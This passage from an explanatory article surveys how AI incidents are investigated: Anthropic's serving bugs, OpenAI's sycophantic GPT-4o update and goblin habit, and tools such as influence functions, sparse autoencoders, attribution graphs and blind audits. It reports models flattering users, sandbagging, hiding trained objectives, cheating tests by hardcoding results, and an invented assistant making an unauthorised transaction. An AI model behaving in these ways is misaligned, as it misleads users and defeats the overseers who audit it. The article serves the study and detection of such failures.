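At first the mistake affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were affected. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

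The history of the third bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers discovered that servers using TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, occasionally dropped the most probable next token from the list that the software chooses from. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions, set some operations to run in a more precise 32-bit format. Two operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable could therefore produce different results, and when they did, the most probable token disappeared from the list.

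Anthropic first added a workaround for the precision problem. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

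### Why ordinary bugs took weeks to find

Cloudflare's automated test detected its outage within minutes, and engineers had restored most services about three hours later. Anthropic deployed a fix for the first of its bugs 30 days after the bug appeared. Most of the reasons Anthropic gives for the delay concern the difficulty of recognising worse output from a language model.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how easily noise could have hidden the first bug. Suppose again that a model passes 70 per cent of 500 tasks, with a standard error of about 2 points. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the score drops by 0.8 per cent of 70, or about 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error. If 16 per cent of requests go to the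 wrong server, the score drops by about 11 points, which engineers would almost certainly notice. This calculation assumes that the evaluation uses the same servers as the public and that every misdirected request fails completely. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a wrong token causes a syntax error in code, Claude may correct it after running the code. An evaluation that scores only the finished program would then record a success, even though the user waited longer and saw more mistakes along the way. In a written program, a corrupted intermediate value is more likely to cause a crash or an obviously wrong result.

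The symptoms also differed between platforms. People can use Claude through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which use different mixtures of hardware. The second and third bugs did not affect customers using Amazon's or Google's service. The routing mistake affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Because the three bugs overlapped, the complaints didn't point to a single cause. They rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the routine change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

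Privacy rules also slowed the work. They limit when Anthropic's engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a failure.

Once Anthropic's engineers had identified the likely causes, ordinary debugging methods worked fairly well. They corrected the routing and rolled back the wrong setting. For the compiler bug, they wrote a small program that produced wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. They could show this program to the people who had developed the affected method without involving a language model. They confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and user reports about Opus 3 fitted the same explanation. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

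### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

When a failure comes from training, investigators have no small program to isolate. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a brief explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

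The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to click thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them.

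Before the release, the update went through several kinds of test.

- *Automated evaluations* covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- *Safety evaluations* mostly looked for direct harm that a malicious user might cause. A model that agrees too readily with a well-meaning user would not necessarily fail them.
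- *An A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, suggested that people liked it.
- *Expert testers* spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both measured whether users liked the answers. If people like flattery, such a test will favour flattering answers when it should flag them.

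OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, it thought the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

### How firmly OpenAI states the cause

In the longer account, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It suggests that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales" once it had combined them. It also believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

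A made-up example shows how changes could be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose training compares a frank reply with a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals both reflect what users enjoy, and each scores the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. Each new signal takes a fifth of the total weight away from the primary signal.

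| Signals in use | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Primary and both new signals | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The frank reply still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, so separate tests would find nothing wrong, but when both are added, training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, and the changes to memory and data may have worked differently. But the example shows why testing each change separately gives little assurance about a combination.

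Restoring the old model was a counterfactual test of the whole update. It showed that the update caused the change in behaviour and was, by the strict definition, a root cause. It didn't show which part of the update was responsible, and the longer account doesn't report any training runs that each left out one change.

OpenAI is more definite in its shorter explanation, where it says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is plausible, and it led OpenAI to plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But the evidence from three days of public use and a rollback also fits several other explanations of the update's problems. OpenAI's other commitments would help whatever the exact cause was. It promised to include sycophancy in the evaluations it uses to decide on a release, let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and give its testers'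 impressions more weight.

### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI investigated a much less serious habit in far more detail. Its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause, which took several months.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't seem alarming, and the investigation went no further until GPT-5.4, when use of the words rose more sharply.

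**The concentration.** The second analysis found that the words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5 per cent of responses contained 33.3 per cent of the mentions, so the rate for Nerdy compared with the rate elsewhere was

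(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI would have expected the words to be spread more evenly.

The personality used a system prompt that told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts OpenAI quotes don't mention creatures. The prompt could explain some of the playfulness, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected the training.

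OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The model had produced these answers during reinforcement learning. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets.

OpenAI does not report the number of data sets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of data sets that yields 76.2 per cent is 21, with creatures scoring higher in 16. A reward unaffected by creatures would favour them in at least 16 of 21 data sets about once in 75 attempts. Even with so few data sets, this is fairly strong evidence that the reward favoured creatures, though it is weaker if the researchers checked many reward signals and reported the most striking one.

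The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or other features of the answers that contained it. Those answers were probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was designed to reward playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so. The distinction matters less for the remedy, since a reward for playfulness would still have increased the number of goblins if playful answers tended to contain them.

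OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The researchers therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions doubled in answers with the prompt, they also roughly doubled in answers without it, although they remained much rarer there.

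OpenAI concludes that "the evidence suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training to other answers. This is plausible, because in the experiments on emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of tasks also changed its behaviour far outside them. But the two rates could also have risen together if some other part of the training favoured the words in every answer. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by training a model without the Nerdy reward and checking whether the words still became more common.

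OpenAI also describes how the model's habit of mentioning goblins could have grown from one stage of training to the next. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

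The search found the words in the data. A similar search would have found nothing in the subliminal learning experiments, where the training data contained only numbers. The words' presence is consistent with the proposed loop, but doesn't show how much of the increase the loop caused.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality or its prompt, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The prompt was therefore not necessary for the habit, which had become part of the model's weights.

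OpenAI employees noticed the goblins in Codex immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. Anyone can use the command to run an ablation, but the result would show only what the instruction does, not where the goblins came from.

### What made the causes traceable

The investigations of the bugs at Anthropic, the update to GPT-4o and the goblins differ in how much the company could learn by changing something and observing the result.

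| Case | What helped the search | What the company changed or measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Dated changes to written software; odd symptoms such as Thai characters | Corrected or reversed the changes; reproduced the compiler bug in a small program | That the compiler bug may also have affected Sonnet 4 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | A sudden change after a single update | Restored the previous model | Which of the combined changes mattered, and how |
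| Goblins, 2026 | Words that a program can count; a concentration in one personality | Compared reward scores; tracked mentions during training; withdrew the personality | That the reward started the habit, and that the habit spread to other answers |

The goblin habit was unusually easy to trace because a program can search millions of answers for a word. OpenAI could reliably measure the same thing in public use, in the answers that the reward signal scored, and in the data for later training. Sycophancy is harder to measure because no particular word identifies it. "That's a great idea" may be flattery or a fair judgement, depending on the conversation, so a person or another model has to assess each answer. A slight bias in medical advice would be even harder to trace through several stages of training, and it would matter far more than mentions of goblins.

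The change in GPT-4o was easy to date because users had the old version one day and the new one a few days later. OpenAI also still had the old weights. The goblin references appeared gradually over several models, so there was no recent version without them to go back to. However, the researchers could compare answers with and without the Nerdy personality within the same model. If the reward had applied to every conversation, the references would have been spread evenly, and the researchers would not have had the clue that led them to the reward signal.

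Neither of OpenAI's published accounts includes the most direct test, which is to retrain the model with one suspected cause removed. The company had practical reasons to skip it. Restoring the old weights could end the harm from GPT-4o, and a full training run would have been an expensive way to find out where the goblins came from. Training a later model without the reward and with filtered data would come closer to a test. But since OpenAI made both changes at once, a drop in goblins would not show which change had worked, and a new model usually differs from the old one in many other ways.

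### How few accounts there are

Public reports with this much technical detail seem to be rare. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it didn't usually share so much about its infrastructure, but did so this time because of the scope and complexity of the bugs. It published another detailed report, on Claude Code, in April 2026. Microsoft's studies cover many more incidents, but they describe most of them only through the percentage in each category.

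The companies whose products failed wrote the detailed accounts themselves. Outsiders could notice the goblins and the flattery, but they couldn't inspect the reward signals, rerun the training or read the conversations that the engineers relied on. Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of high demand, but its users can't verify this. This doesn't make the accounts unreliable, and all of them contain admissions that the companies could have left out. But outsiders can't check whether the investigators overlooked a cause or chose to report the least embarrassing of several.

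A company is also more likely to publish an investigation that found an answer, particularly a harmless one. The public would rarely hear about a case in which engineers searched for months, found no cause and trained a new model. These accounts therefore show that developers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a model's training, but not how often they succeed.

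## Can tools trace a behaviour back to training data or internal features?

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward signal largely because a program can count how often a word appears. Most behaviours can't be measured by counting words, so investigators need tools that work on the model itself. Training data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced a given output. Interpretability researchers look for understandable concepts in the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer.

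There are good reasons to hope that this research will produce something like a stack trace. A developer can record every number that a model calculates, change one of them and run the model again. The main obstacle is that the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, but researchers have begun to label some of them. An ideal tool would show the steps that led to an answer and the training examples behind each step.

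### Influence functions

Measuring each training example's influence by retraining without it would take one training run per example. Researchers instead estimate the result with a formula from robust statistics, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

- ∇L(example) lists the slopes of the loss on the training example, one for each weight. It describes how the example pushes the weights.
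- H, the Hessian, is a table of how each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into an estimated shift in the weights, allowing for the resistance of the other examples.
- ∇L(test) lists the slopes of the loss on the output under investigation. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds up the products.

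The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The result estimates how the loss on the test output would change if the example counted slightly more in training. A negative influence means the example made that output more likely.

In the learned mail filter, suppose that only the weight for the word "invoice" can change. The filter gave the genuine invoice a fraud probability of 0.85, so the slope of the loss on it is 0.85. For a fraudulent training mail that contains the word and has a probability of 0.3, the slope is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. With one weight, H is a single number. To get the effect of one whole mail, add up *p*(1 − *p*) over the 300 training mails that contain the word instead of taking an average. If the total is 60, the influence is

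−0.85 × (1/60) × (−0.7) ≈ 0.01

One more mail like this would raise the loss on the genuine invoice by about 0.01. Removing the existing one would lower the weight from 1.20 to about 1.19. Removing ten such mails would lower it by roughly 0.12, and the filter would still block the invoice.

### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian for the mail filter's five weights has 25 entries. For a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸, which would take up about two million terabytes at two bytes each, before anyone tried to invert it. Researchers therefore use approximations. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three of them:

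- GradSim leaves out the Hessian and scores an example by how closely its slopes resemble those of the test output.
- TrackStar estimates the Hessian from compressed versions of the slopes.
- K-FAC builds each layer's part of the table from much smaller tables, and is in theory the most faithful of the three.

Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using a refinement of K-FAC called EK-FAC. They observed that the influence scores depended more on a text's surface features than on its meaning.

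The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the standard fixes change what the formula measures, so it no longer estimates the effect of removing a training example.

Random seeds and overlapping causes would complicate even an exact calculation of each example's influence, just as they complicate retraining. If thousands of similar examples taught a model to flatter, each could receive a score near zero.

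### How researchers check the estimates

The usual check is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers train many models, each on a different random subset of the data. For each model, they add up the influence scores of the examples in its subset to predict its output on the test case. They then rank the models by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

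For instance, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 100 times, each time on half of the training text. It also retrains the model without the highest-ranked passages and compares the result with that of removing random passages.

Researchers can afford to train GPT-2 hundreds of times, but not the models behind commercial chatbots. The limited evidence on larger models isn't encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

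### How often attribution finds the right documents

Researchers can avoid most of the retraining if they already know where a model learned something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Because the facts were invented, the model could only have learned each one from the documents about it. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in a format that appeared in none of those documents, and measured how many of the documents about that fact each attribution method ranked at the top.

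When each fact appeared in only one training document, the tracing method TRAK found that document about 90 per cent of the time, and EK-FAC found it 70 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of TRAK's top 50 results were correct, compared with 45 per cent of EK-FAC's. TRAK found almost none of the correct documents once irrelevant ones written in the same format as the questions were added. In another task, which used invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 32 per cent.

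This is a problem for incident investigators, because a behaviour frequent enough to cause complaints probably comes from many training examples. BM25, a text search that only matches words, did well throughout because every invented function had a distinctive name, but it would be little help with flattery.

Yu and colleagues also found much of the reason for the failures. For each token, the slope of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct token:

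slope of usual loss = (1 − *p*) × slope of log-odds loss

If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with a probability of 0.99, that word's slope shrinks by a factor of 100. The rest of the document then outweighs the words that taught the fact. The researchers replaced the usual loss with the log-odds loss, which avoids this shrinkage, and scored each document only by its highest-scoring tokens. In one test, which mixed 50 documents per fact with irrelevant ones, these changes raised a simple method's share of correct documents from 1 to 100 per cent.

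This large improvement strengthens the case for better tools. The researchers developed the corrections on the same benchmark, but the new loss also improved results on an independent one, where they checked the results by retraining. Scoring only a few tokens suits facts, which often depend on a few words. It may work less well for a tone or habit that runs through whole answers.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on data from pretraining, where models learn most of what they know. They trained one model on a collection of text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. Comparing the models let them check that those sentences had taught the property before they tested whether influence functions would find them. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property, and how often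 they did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of larger models in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

An attribution tool isn't necessarily wrong when it picks out a training example that lacks the property. In another experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, researchers removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the model still learned the construction from related ones. An investigator could therefore be given a correct example and not see how it relates to the failure.

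The results also depend on which output the investigator chooses to trace. An investigator who asks which training examples made one flattering reply about a business plan more likely may get examples about business plans rather than examples of flattery. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore defines influence on a behaviour instead of on the loss for a single reply. The behaviour can be any measure that changes smoothly with the model's weights. One way to get such a measure for flattery is to find a feature inside the model that represents it.

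### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list usually has several unrelated roles, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has positions in the list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few components from a large catalogue:

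*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *h* is the list of activations. Each *d* is a feature, a fixed direction in the space of possible activations, and each *z* measures how active that feature is. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a definition in which an encoder calculates the *z* values and a decoder holds the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the *z* values at or near zero. The catalogue can contain millions of features, but only a few are active at once.

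Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, often with the help of another language model. A label such as "Texas" can look more exact than it is. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found features that seemed to mean "say 'during'", but no feature was active in all twelve prompts.

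### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the closest of these tools to a stack trace. They show which features were active while a model processed a prompt, how strongly each affected the others, and how those features led to the next token.

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a set of features to replace the neurons that process information at each token. They keep the model's original attention layers, which move information between tokens. For a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

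To study one prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which supply whatever the replacement gets wrong. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The strength of a connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is

A = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes those that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explained. People then group features with similar meanings by hand.

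*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

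This is a counterfactual test on an intermediate step, like changing a variable in a running program. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples come from the successful cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures have known causes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because "B" was the letter of the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled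 words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin. Unusual inputs like this one often matter in incidents.

A graph can also be wrong about the steps it does show, because the replacement model may reach the same output as the original in a different way. In tests on the original model, the graph's measure of how much one feature affects another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each one still needs an experiment to test it. A stack trace, by contrast, records what the program did and points to lines that an engineer can correct. A graph also doesn't show how training produced its features.

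### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can better isolate the effect of training by comparing two versions of a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses this method to explain why narrow training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o. They ran the model on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad code or bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. They then used each feature's direction as a steering vector on the original model, and selected the 10 that most strongly produced malicious answers.

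The strongest of these was most active in texts that quote morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss. Since those characters also do other harmful things, the model becomes malicious in general. This would explain why nobody could predict the result by reading the code examples.

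The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the ordinary evaluation still found no malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice examples were bad, and only at a much higher share for code.

Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew what the behaviour was, could reproduce it easily, had questions that triggered it and compared versions separated by a short period of fine-tuning. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o would have met some of these conditions once users had complained, but it combined many changes. If a behaviour emerges over months of training, the versions before and after may differ in so many features that the relevant ones are hard to identify.

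A better comparison can remove some of the irrelevant differences. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on harmful examples with one trained on harmless examples from the same field. This cancels out features that became more active only because both models were trained on medical text, for instance. People then read descriptions of the 200 features that differ most in each field and select among them.

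### Blind audits for hidden objectives

In these experiments the researchers knew what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a harder test in 2025. They deliberately trained an objective into a model and asked four teams to find it.

Lindsey and colleagues, who later studied the same model, describe how it acquired the objective. It was trained on invented documents about a study of reward models, which predict how human raters would score an answer. According to the documents, reward models had odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to satisfy others that the training had never rewarded, for example by adding a second poem about the one a user had asked for. The hidden objective was therefore to please reward models in general.

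*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's concealed objective. This shows that people can discover such an objective without being told what it is, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. The organisers also could not repeat the test with the same people once those people knew the answer.

A later audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was less successful. One team had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities during tests. It classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second, when it could also train the models. The opposing team had built the models to be misleading, so accidental failures may be easier to recognise.

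Sheshadri and colleagues made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model by chat and, in most tests, also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

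| Additional tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three most successful tools only vary the model's input and need no access to its activations. Tools that read or change the activations, including sparse autoencoders, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone.

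The agent failed partly because it misused good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, and models much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist, so higher success rates are probably possible.

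These audits also test only part of an investigation. The agent succeeded if it identified the behaviour, and it did not have to explain which training had caused it. After a public incident, users have usually identified the behaviour already.

### Activity, effect and origin

An explanation based on features can involve three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a feature was active when the model gave an answer, that changing the feature changes the answer, and that a particular training choice created or strengthened the feature.

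A feature's activity is the easiest thing to establish, but it may explain little about a particular answer. In the model with the hidden objective, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the supposed preferences of reward models. It was active in all 100 short conversations, including ones that had nothing to do with those preferences. Without the chat format, it was active in only one of the same sentences. A feature that is active in every conversation can't by itself explain why the model mentioned chocolate in one reply and behaved normally in another.

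An experiment can establish that a feature affects a behaviour. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would start an unrequested second poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. But a feature can affect a behaviour without being its main cause. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, most of the support for this answer came from ordinary cooking features and only a little from the features for reward models, yet suppressing the features for reward models still changed the answer to "vegetables". An investigator who ran only that experiment might have blamed the hidden objective and overlooked a separate habit of recommending chocolate, which the training had also created. An investigator could also wrongly dismiss a real cause, because suppressing one of several sufficient causes changes nothing, as with the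 blocked invoice.

Steering a normal model by adding the toxic persona feature shows only that the feature can produce malicious answers. Subtracting the feature from a misaligned model is better evidence that it caused that model's malicious answers, since this removes a suspected cause from the model that failed.

To establish where a behaviour came from, researchers have to compare training runs. Wang and colleagues could do this because they controlled the training. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers from the same fields, repeated the runs with three random seeds, and varied the share of bad examples. Only the incorrect answers made the models broadly malicious. These comparisons are strong evidence that the data caused the behaviour, and they did not depend on the sparse autoencoder. Its features helped to explain how the data had this effect.

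A developer investigating an incident starts with one finished model and a long list of data sets, reward signals and settings that might be responsible. Attribution scores and feature comparisons can shorten the list, but to confirm that an item caused the behaviour, the developer still has to retrain the model without it.

### What investigators can establish with different access

Most of these methods require the weights, and many also require the training data. People harmed by an AI product usually have neither. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers records of the product in use, such as logs and prompts, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is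 limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

They illustrate the difference with an invented incident. A financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a false entry in the documents the assistant consults, malicious instructions hidden in its input, an update to the model, or a weak check on transactions.

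| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that provides the model | White-box | Attribution links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
| The financial firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

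The financial firm can replay the incident with and without the suspect document, which is an ordinary counterfactual test. The regulator can only probe the product from outside or build a substitute model that imitates it. Even probing may fail if the provider has updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, dated record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it.

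A "high" confidence rating seems too generous for the provider's finding if it depends on attribution alone. The measured accuracy of attribution varies widely, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating such results as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause. The provider could justify the rating by fine-tuning the model again without the suspect examples and repeating the clients' conversations. This would take fairly little computation, because only the fine-tuning data is suspect.

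Nobody has yet tested the proposed framework on a collection of real investigations. But outsiders who documented the failures of Grok and ChatGPT in 2025 already faced the imbalance it describes.

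## What can be reconstructed after an AI agent causes an incident?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, gives it the task, then carries out each action it requests and returns the result until the task ends. After an agent deletes a database or sends a confidential file to a stranger, investigators want to know what it did and why.

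A complete log can show what the agent did, because its actions pass through software that can record them. Finding out why it did so is much harder, because the reason lies partly in the model's weights. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, often suggests a reason. But it is also an output of the model, so investigators have to test it against other evidence.

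### A framework for agent incidents

Aviation investigators trace an accident through several levels, from an airline's management down to a pilot's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to agents. It sorts possible causes into three groups and lists the records that would help identify each.

| Group | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
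| System factors, which stay the same from one use to the next | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Documentation, change logs, logs of each part of the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors, which belong to the particular task | An unclear request, excessive permissions, a malicious web page | The user's prompt, the material the agent read, the state and errors of its tools |
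| Cognitive errors, which are flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Overlooking an error message, misreading a request | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions, timestamps |

The term "cognitive error" describes visible behaviour and does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind. Reasoning traces, outputs and actions are useful for investigating all three groups, but for cognitive errors they are nearly the only evidence available.

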